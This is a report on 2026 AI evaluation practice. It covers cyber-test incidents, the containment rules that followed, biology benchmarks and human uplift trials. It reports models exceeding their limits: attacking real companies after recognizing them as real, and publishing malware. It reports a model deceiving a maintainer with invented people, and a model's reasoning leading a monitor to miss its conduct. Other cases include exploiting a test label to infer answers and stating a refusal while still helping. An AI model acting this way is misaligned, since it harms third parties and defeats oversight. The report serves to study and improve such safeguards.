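In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organizations. All six took place in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

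Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. The model attacked the real company, took passwords and accessed a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It eventually identified the target as real and continued anyway. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it identified the company as real. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the attacks.

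Anthropic initially said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because Claude had believed everything was simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The research model may have stopped only by luck, since it carried on in most replays. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

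Irregular's environment also affected OpenAI, which reported that one of its models attacked a real website whose name matched that of a fictional target (OpenAI, 2026).

AISI, by contrast, had opened the internet connection on purpose, so that models could download tools as a human attacker would. It was comparing two ranges in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

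The behavior began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring caught it on July 28. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the 122 runs were not fully independent. This makes it harder to estimate how often a model would behave this way on its own.

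### New rules for containment

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. It then asked every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to accept new rules, set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

- tests run without internet access by default, and evaluators verify this before each one;
- the model first tries to escape from the test environment, under close human supervision, so that evaluators can find weaknesses;
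- evaluators confirm that every task has a solution;
- the instructions state which targets and actions are allowed;
- a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic also wants evaluators to tell models "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access. A false claim gives a model a reason to treat real systems as part of the test. A later AISI test gives evidence that a direct order helps. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a task with simulated software projects that it was not supposed to attack. The model attacked them in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. Adding the prohibition greatly reduced the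 attacks, but a developer that runs thousands of tests would still see some violations.

Monitors can also fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real.

AISI tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests. By October 1 it was ready to resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access and reports incidents. Irregular is writing a guide to running such tests safely.

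Neither Anthropic's rules nor OpenAI's list specifies who would compensate a company that a model attacks during a test. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that is not a promise to pay. Liability matters most to small evaluators, which may be unable to afford either a lawsuit or insurance. Closing off the internet may also make a model score lower than it would in a criminal's hands, because real attackers can look things up and download tools.

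### Do the scores predict real attacks?

The incidents were also an unintended check on the tests, and they showed that the skills transfer to real systems. Claude broke into real companies through basic weaknesses, such as poor passwords, much as models do in ranges without defenders. In AISI's worst case, an attentive person stopped the attack, and most ranges have no such person. There were too few incidents to establish how often models would succeed.

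AISI has better-controlled evidence from testing models on its own computer systems. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data. Finding it cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Neither the incidents nor this experiment involved criminals. AISI cautioned that its study of how fast models are improving at hacking does not show how well they would do against defended, real-world systems. Test scores also don't measure how many people will try to use models for hacking.

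Frontier scores may be more useful as a forecast of what cheap models will soon be able to do. AISI compared open and closed models and estimated that the best open ones were four to seven months behind. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro also made the least progress. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, has since matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three newer ranges, though neither model completed the hardest one.

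If open models continue to trail by the same amount, one could match GPT-6 Astra's result on Zero Energy by about spring 2027, and anyone could then run it without safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organizations to reassess their defenses now.

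## Building and checking biological tests

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network, but they cannot make a biological weapon to see how much a model helps. They instead use safe tasks that resemble steps towards making one. Some tests check what a model knows or whether it can explain why an experiment failed. Others require it to plan a project or do work that biologists already do on a computer, such as designing a protein.

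The choice of proxy depends on a guess about where an attacker would get stuck. OpenAI assumes that novices mostly lack laboratory skill, especially the tacit knowledge people gain by doing experiments, so its tests for the High threshold cover troubleshooting. For experts, it assumes that designing a new pathogen is an important obstacle, so its tests for the Critical threshold use harmless design and prediction problems. If either assumption is wrong, the tests based on it may provide little information about the danger, even if they are well made.

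Some proxy tasks differ greatly from the act they represent. In one test, OpenAI asked models to predict the results of an unpublished academic experiment on how well certain bat viruses enter mammalian cells. The experimenters used stand-in viruses that could not reproduce, and they introduced no new mutations. OpenAI concedes that this task is less relevant to a threat than real design work, but thinks both need similar reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.42, below the provisional threshold of 0.75 that OpenAI chose after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

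### Making the Virology Capabilities Test

Question sets with automatic marking are the most common kind of biological test. Epoch AI found that they made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the closest to a common standard. Anthropic has described it as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the AI Safety Fund, which developers helped finance, supported the work.

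SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the group made the test. The group recruited virologists, many of them at a conference, who had at least a year of graduate research and averaged nearly six years' experience. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

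Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, and neither the writers nor the reviewers knew each other's identities. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts who could use a search engine, and discarded any question the non-experts answered correctly. More than a third of the questions were removed, leaving 322, of which 221 include an image. The test covers methods that could be used for both medicine and misuse. It leaves out general molecular biology, which any laboratory uses, and a small amount of material that SecureBio judged too hazardous.

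For the baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each one questions from those areas. This is fairer than giving everyone the same questions, since a specialist in one method may never have used another. Thirty-six virologists took part and averaged 22.1%. SecureBio then compared each model with each expert on the questions that expert had received. However, an individual's score may be based on few questions, and in a later SecureBio test one expert answered only two.

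The average is low partly because of how the test is marked. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a test-taker must select every true one and no false ones. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert judges each correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The expert will get the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78⁶). A model that judges 92% of the statements correctly will score about 61%. On these assumptions, a 14-point difference in accuracy on single statements becomes a 38-point difference in scores, which can make the gap in understanding look larger than it is.

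### Scores so far

Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. When SecureBio published the test in 2025, o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. Gemini 3.1 Pro later outscored all of them, and GPT-5.5 did the same in April 2026.

| Test-taker | VCT score reported by SecureBio or from its tests |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own fields | 22.1% |
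| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% |
| o3 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, before release | about 61% |

The newest figure comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which also shows Claude Opus 5.5 near the top.

These figures may not be comparable with scores from elsewhere, because developers use different sets of questions under the same name. OpenAI's set has 350 questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full benchmark as 279 questions and uses only the 107 that need no image, on which experts scored 21.1%.

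### Quizzes, protocols and agents

VCT sits between simpler quizzes and tests of agents. One such quiz, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), asks multiple-choice questions about biological and chemical knowledge that could contribute to a weapon, so a model can do well by recalling facts. LAB-Bench, from the research organization FutureHouse, is closer to laboratory work, with questions on biological sequences, research tools and protocols (the written instructions for an experiment). Epoch AI's researchers considered both benchmarks "now largely saturated", according to Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026).

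Changing the format can make an old test useful again. OpenAI removed the answer choices from 108 of LAB-Bench's protocol questions. Each question describes a procedure with a serious error and the failed result, and models had to write the correction themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, below OpenAI's threshold of 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists with doctorates. This was the only one of OpenAI's four troubleshooting tests on which the model scored below the threshold. High scores on a saturated multiple-choice test may thus depend more on the answer choices than on the model's ability to troubleshoot.

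In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools and three tasks: writing code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and getting a sequence past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. All the agents they tested beat the median expert on all three. The agents did best where published knowledge and good documentation existed, and less well where a task required new reasoning. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes the same pattern, with models closer to human level when the work requires biological creativity.

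Design tasks are harder to mark than quizzes because nobody knows whether a new design works until someone makes it, and making it may be the dangerous part. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) avoids this by using only design problems for which laboratory measurements already exist. Language models and human writers drafted scenarios from international biosecurity reports, a filter kept those with matching measurements, and experts checked that the rest were feasible. This is cheap and safe, but it limits the test to designs that someone has already measured, and the public measurements may have been in a model's training data.

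### Guessing and shortcuts

A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options will be right a quarter of the time. Guessing is almost useless on VCT, because a model must judge every statement in a question correctly to get it right. A model that guessed at random on each statement would get a four-statement question right 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right 0.1% of the time.

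Models can still pick up clues about the answers from the test itself. One of OpenAI's retired tests gave models five candidate proteins and asked which ones would bind to a target. Only one did, which the test was meant to hide from the models. A model choosing at random among all possible combinations would succeed about 3% of the time, while one guessing a single protein would succeed 20% of the time, not far short of OpenAI's 30% threshold. When OpenAI read the records, it found that some early versions of its models had inferred that there was only one answer from a label in the test software that included "single_true". GPT-6 Astra scored zero anyway, so the leak did not inflate its result.

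SecureBio has since written VCT-v2, which is meant to be more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on it and 57.8% on the original, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. The similar scores are fairly good evidence that the models' lead over the experts does not come from clues in the wording, although the new version may share some of the old one's weaknesses.

### Disputed answers

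Every answer in VCT is the agreed view of a few virologists. SecureBio found that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying that view, while leading models were surprisingly good at it. It attributes this to the models having learned the opinions of hundreds of specialists from papers, forums and patents. It also found a few questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the answer key. The models may be wrong, or the reviewers may have missed something, and a panel whose members score lower than the models is poorly placed to decide which.

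Errors in the answer key also limit how high a model can score. On TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about unpublished protocols, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.0%, slightly below GPT-5.5. OpenAI suggested that the test might be saturated and the difference might be noise. A test can saturate at around 50% only if many of the remaining questions are ambiguous, wrongly marked or nearly impossible. Or the newer model may be no better at this kind of problem. Someone would have to review the failed questions one by one to tell which explanation is right.

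Automated scoring can also be unreliable. In another of OpenAI's retired tests, models designed DNA sequences and a separate prediction program scored them. OpenAI expected that, as models improved, it would become hard to distinguish real skill from imitation of the program's mistakes. The replacement tests use laboratory results.

Refusals complicate the marking further. On 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI developed with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, GPT-5.4 scored 65% if refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% if they counted as right, so whether it crossed the 80% threshold depended on how refusals were marked. SecureBio usually leaves refused questions out. This works well when refusals are few, but Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of one SecureBio test, so its high score on the rest means little.

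Models sometimes state a refusal but still help with the request. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on ABLE, which divides a protein-design project into one planning task and eight practical ones. On the planning task, the model stated a refusal in every run, but often went on to research an "alternative" that met many of the original request's criteria. A grader who checked only for refusals would have marked those answers as safe.

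### What writing cannot test

VCT is about tacit knowledge, but the test requires putting that knowledge into words. A good score shows that a model can give the advice an experienced colleague would give, but not that a beginner could follow it, notice that the cells looked wrong or keep a sample free of contamination.

One objection is that anyone able to ask such detailed questions must already know a lot of virology. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that tutorials and the models themselves can bring a person to the point of getting stuck, which is where VCT begins. Both claims are plausible. Trials with human participants can settle the matter, but a written test can't because its questions are already written.

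Newer tests are meant to reflect the messiness of real laboratory work more closely. In November 2026 OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, which tests how well agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that the charts and images in scientific papers may be clearer than what scientists usually see. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. A simulation also requires the model to plan and carry out steps in order, but its designers still decide what can go wrong.

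### After the experts lose

Models have now passed the expert baseline, which was meant to make scores meaningful, but there is little agreement on what that implies. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* concluded from the first VCT results that public AI systems risk turning amateurs into capable attackers. SecureBio was more cautious, writing that the test does not measure hazard as such because all the methods in it have everyday beneficial uses. But it also recommended that public models withhold expert guidance on the methods most likely to cause mass harm.

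OpenAI took a middle course with the GPT-5.6 models. They scored above the threshold on three of its four troubleshooting tests, so it treated them as High as a precaution, while saying that further laboratory studies might change its mind. This is a sensible way to use a proxy when safeguards impose an acceptable burden and the danger is grave, but the scores alone do not establish that the models help novices.

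In 2025, SecureBio asked some of its participants, after they had finished the questions, whether a model that matched their performance would help them in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains, yet none said they used such models in their work. Habits have probably changed since then, but the answers are another reason for caution, because they show that a model can outscore experts on a test before it has any effect on their work.

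Once a model has beaten every expert, comparing it with experts cannot measure further progress. SecureBio responded with World-Class Biology (WCB), a set of 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, with written answers and a marking scheme. OpenAI moved to design problems, for which it sets thresholds by consulting experts rather than testing them. Those thresholds are easier to dispute because they rest on opinions about what level of ability would be dangerous.

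### The dispute over secrecy

Most of these tests are at least partly secret because hard questions about dangerous laboratory methods, published with verified answers, could help the people the tests are meant to guard against. Publication would also risk contamination, where the questions end up in a model's training data. OpenAI could call its Gryphon questions uncontaminated because it had never published them.

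Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes in it. The "single_true" label was in a private dataset, and OpenAI had reported scores from that test before it disclosed the flaw. An independent biologist could not have found the flaw by reading those scores. Epoch AI makes a similar complaint about developers' biological evaluations other than benchmarks, saying there is too little information to work out what a result means. Benchmarks, by contrast, usually come with example questions that readers can examine.

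Secrecy about how tests are graded causes more trouble than secrecy about threats. OpenAI withholds the attack scenarios behind its safeguards, and few people would want it to publish them. But the details critics need most are safe to publish: the number of experts, how they were matched to questions, how refusals were treated and the rate of disagreement with the answer key.

There are several partial remedies:

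- **Samples and methods.** SecureBio publishes technical reports and a public dashboard of scores, and compares its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra with the AEF-1 standard for evaluators. Readers can check the procedure but not the questions.
- **Trusted reviewers.** OpenAI shared its scenarios with selected outsiders for feedback. This can catch errors, but OpenAI chose the reviewers.
- **Split tests.** Open Philanthropy's proposal to publish part of a benchmark and hide the rest would let outsiders inspect some real questions.
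- **Temporary secrecy.** OpenAI's Bio-Probe uses 21 experimental results that seven academics have not yet shared publicly. If they publish them, outsiders will be able to check the answers, though the test will then be open to contamination.
- **Private sets held by a government.** The European Commission's new tests are an example.

The last of these is the most promising, because a government can keep the questions from both the public and the companies while letting cleared scientists inspect them. But the inspectors may not be independent of the people who wrote the questions. Under the European contract, SecureBio will both write tests and perform quality assurance. Having a second team try to answer the questions without seeing the answer key would be a better check than relying on the first team's own quality assurance.

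Safeguards can also hinder scrutiny. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduced a review of how far benchmark scores are from an estimate of real danger. Turner tried to use AI agents to check the draft's facts, but nearly every model refused because of the subject, so Turner checked them by hand.

### What SecureBio found in the latest models

SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. That gave it 15 business days, less than the EU code's 20 but much more than the week it had with GPT-5.5.

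The model's knowledge scores were mixed. It beat GPT-6 Astra by about three points on VCT and improved slightly on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers organisms that experts consider especially open to misuse. It did worse on molecular biology and on WCB. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological ability. On ReproBAIT, where an agent has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers, a version of the model without safeguards reached between 77.9% and 106.6% of the original tools' performance, depending on the task.

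ReproBAIT also shows how much an average depends on the choice of tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 82%. In a later comparison over six tasks, the safeguards-off version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69%, and the safeguards-off version of GPT-6 Astra scored 83%. Comparing the original 82% with Astra's 83% would have suggested almost no progress.

SecureBio tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra whose outer filters were off but which should still have refused dangerous requests by itself. It refused only 2.1% of requests in the test on evading DNA manufacturers' checks, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. In some cases it substituted a harmless sequence and kept helping, and SecureBio warned that such help could also work for a harmful one. The full product with its filters on blocked every request throughout, but an attacker might get around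 the filters, and OpenAI can turn them off for trusted customers.

SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, and by November 6 OpenAI had supplied a version that refused every request with the filters off. A test of behavior had thus led to a change in a model before its release, a clear benefit of outside evaluation. OpenAI used the knowledge scores less directly, as evidence in its published assessments of its models. Anthropic has also drawn on SecureBio's work, testing Claude Mythos Preview with a set of longer virology tasks, a test of evading DNA screening, and VCT, according to *SecureBio*, an online profile of the group.

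Developers and outsiders can get very different results when they test the same safeguards. BioTIER, another SecureBio test, has 542 prompts, including some that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts. OpenAI's own test rated 94.3% of Sol's responses to the test's most severe prompts as safe. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the tests use different prompts and a response can be safe without being a refusal, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's figure would have had little reason to worry.

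A model's refusals can also change after its release. SecureBio now reruns BioTIER regularly, as its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, most models' results stayed flat, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to about 57%.

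## Testing people with and without the model

Written tests of a model don't show whether a beginner could apply its knowledge. To test this directly, researchers run an uplift trial, in which they recruit people, randomly choose who may use the model, give everyone the same task and compare the results. Random assignment should spread talent and diligence fairly evenly across both groups, so a difference too large to be luck is evidence that the model caused it.

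### How a trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial of this kind. It ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts. Because the threat being studied was an untrained person, the researchers recruited 153 adults with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. All participants received four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician assigned them to groups.

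The control group should have whatever an attacker would have without AI. At Active Site this meant search engines, videos, textbooks and online forums, which participants could read but not post in. Software blocked email, messaging and AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

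Participants worked on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, such as keeping human cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA. All the materials were harmless. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their supplies from a list that included useless ones. They could try as often as they liked.

Graders who know which group a sample came from may favor one side, so good trials hide this from them. Active Site's participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers who did no grading mixed the groups' samples together. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, so their expectations may still affect how hard they try.

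Researchers should also choose the main outcome and the stopping rule in advance. If the model makes no difference and they test 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Checking the data repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result also makes a false positive more likely. Hong and colleagues registered one main outcome (completion of the three core tasks) and a fixed period of eight weeks. They lowered the passing mark for one task after the work had ended, but before anyone analyzing the data knew who had used AI, so they could not have picked the new mark to favor a result.

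### Trials with written plans

In the first well-known trials, people wrote plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the research institute RAND, teams of three played attackers such as a doomsday cult. They had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Eight experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The eight main teams with a chatbot from summer 2023 averaged 3.30, and the four with only the internet averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

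One of the two chatbots refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to search engines. The makeup of the teams seems to have mattered more than the model. Two extra teams with a chatbot but little knowledge of biology or AI got the lowest and third-lowest scores. Another extra team, skilled at jailbreaking, got the highest score, mostly by reading scientific papers carefully. However, it had fewer graders and skipped a discussion that lowered the other teams' scores. Walsh (2024) objected that RAND may have overstated its findings by concluding that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because it had studied only the planning.

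OpenAI published its own trial the same month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about five stages of making a biological threat, half of each group with GPT-4 and half without. Experts scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. The two gains are not comparable because the biologists had a version without safeguards, while the students had the public version and spent time trying to get around its refusals.

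Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of outcomes it had tested. OpenAI noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome tested. It also argued that the usual statistics are designed to prevent false alarms, but in a safety test, missing a danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm.

By 2025 the planning trials were producing different results. To test Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the drafts. People with only the internet averaged 25%, while those who also had a version of the model without safeguards averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

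Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8 times or less was acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. The result fell below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger. This was wise, because the estimate is imprecise. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on each average but doesn't say whether the margin is a confidence interval or the spread among participants. At the extremes of both ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3.

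The upper limit had another flaw. With the control group at 25%, a perfect score would have been only four times as high, so no model could have reached fivefold uplift. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a rise of 80 percentage points, no model could have met it either.

### Trials in the laboratory and at the computer

Trials that test planning cannot show whether anyone could carry out the plan. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2024. Anthropic saw no uplift among eight people doing basic procedures, but even those without AI did surprisingly well. It then helped fund the much larger Active Site trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

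At Active Site, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Some results suggested that AI helped with parts of the work. On cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing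 how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

The Forum had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and its members would welcome the main result. But the researchers kept control of the design, registered it beforehand and published their analysis code, which makes a biased result less likely.

A trial with models of the same generation found large gains on computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was above the expert virologists' average.

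The paper reports the gain as "4.16×", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but this is a ratio of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, or about three and a half times, which is a smaller multiple than the increase in odds. The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten people answered all the multiple-choice and short-answer questions, alternating between AI and no AI in a fixed order, and only the 47 who did the programming tasks were randomly assigned. The effect is probably too large for these flaws to explain entirely, but its exact size is uncertain.

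### Why plans and laboratory work can disagree

A plan can score well and still fail in practice, because graders give credit for each good part even if an essential part is wrong. With Claude Opus 4, participants' average score more than doubled, but none of them had a plan that would have worked. OpenAI warned that participants who used its model may have given more complete answers because models write at length, while people who search the internet do not record everything they find.

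Both groups in Active Site's study rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys hands-on skills better than text. Over time, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Novices may also be unable to tell when a model is wrong. The models at Active Site often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and supplies for the cloning task. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the control group, but they asked for the right ones about as often. A grader might reward a confident, detailed list of supplies unless the rubric checked every item on it.

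Experiments also give participants feedback. When cells die, a person without AI learns that something went wrong and can try again, so the control group can catch up over eight weeks. Someone who writes a plan in two days gets no such feedback.

The trials may disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's 2.53-fold gain is just inside Active Site's interval for a typical task, which has an upper limit of 2.62. One figure compares scores and the other compares success rates, but Active Site did not rule out a gain of that size in the laboratory.

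### How many people a trial needs

Suppose 5% of novices complete a task without AI and researchers want to know whether AI doubles that to 10%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the doubling if it is real. The number needed in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.075 × 0.925) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 435

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction, and the 0.842 from the 80% power. The 0.075 is the average of the two success rates, and the final 0.05 is the difference between them. A researcher who tests only for improvement, as Active Site did, needs fewer participants, about 340 per group, but that is still far more than any published trial has had.

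| Trial | Number compared | Result without and with the model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 4 and 8 teams | 3.52 and 3.30 out of 9 | 95% interval for the change of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, calculated from the published scores |
| OpenAI | 25 and 25 biologists, 25 and 25 students | Gains of 0.88 and 0.25 out of 10 | Not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 per group | 25% and 63% | ±13 points on each average |
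| Hong and colleagues | 76 and 77 people | 6.6% and 5.2% | 95% interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people in all | About 5% and 17% | 95% interval for the odds ratio of 2.63 to 6.87 |

Small trials can still detect large effects. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 5% to 15% requires 141 people per group, and detecting a rise from 5% to 20% requires 76, the number Active Site had. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% to succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference that is much easier to detect. The work proved harder than they had expected from their pilot tests. Using the control group's actual success rate, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

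Active Site's result has a 95% interval from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. This excludes the rise of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for and the 15 points that a panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted. It does not exclude a doubling from 6.6% to about 13%, which could matter a great deal if the task were a real step towards a pandemic.

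If none of the ten people in a group finishes the task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That uncertainty makes Anthropic's hope of running trials with thousands of participants seem more reasonable.

### What weakens a trial

Participants have different motives from a determined attacker, who might keep going for years. Zhang and colleagues paid most of the people who answered their written questions by the hour, with no reward for good answers. They argued that this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to try hard. Active Site added a bonus for finishing the study, but 25 of its 153 participants still left early or missed too many sessions. The researchers counted them as failures unless they had already finished.

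Many people also use models badly. Some of Active Site's participants hardly used AI, and 40% of those who had access to it never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the novices using them. But using AI more did not always help, since the Active Site participants who used it most were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

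If people in the control group secretly use AI, the model being tested looks less helpful than it is. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's control group admitted to some use. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but others may have used AI without admitting it. Suppose that in the earlier example a fifth of the control group secretly used AI and got its full benefit. The control group's success rate would rise from 5% to 6%, and researchers would need about 720 people per group to detect the remaining difference. As AI spreads into search engines and office software, a control group without it becomes harder to arrange and less like ordinary life. Anthropic now defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, which keeps the standard fixed, but recruits still have whatever knowledge they have gained from AI since then.

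The models tested may be out of date before the results are published. Four frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and in an account published by METR (2026), one of its researchers describes how hard this made it to inform release decisions. Participants got GPT-5 only two weeks before the trial ended. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. The newest models now score far higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than those in the trial.

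Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. At about $12,400 per participant, a trial with two groups of 435 people would cost almost $11 million, more than CAISSI's annual allocation. The actual cost would probably be lower because, according to METR, most of the costs are fixed. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, a bigger obstacle than money.

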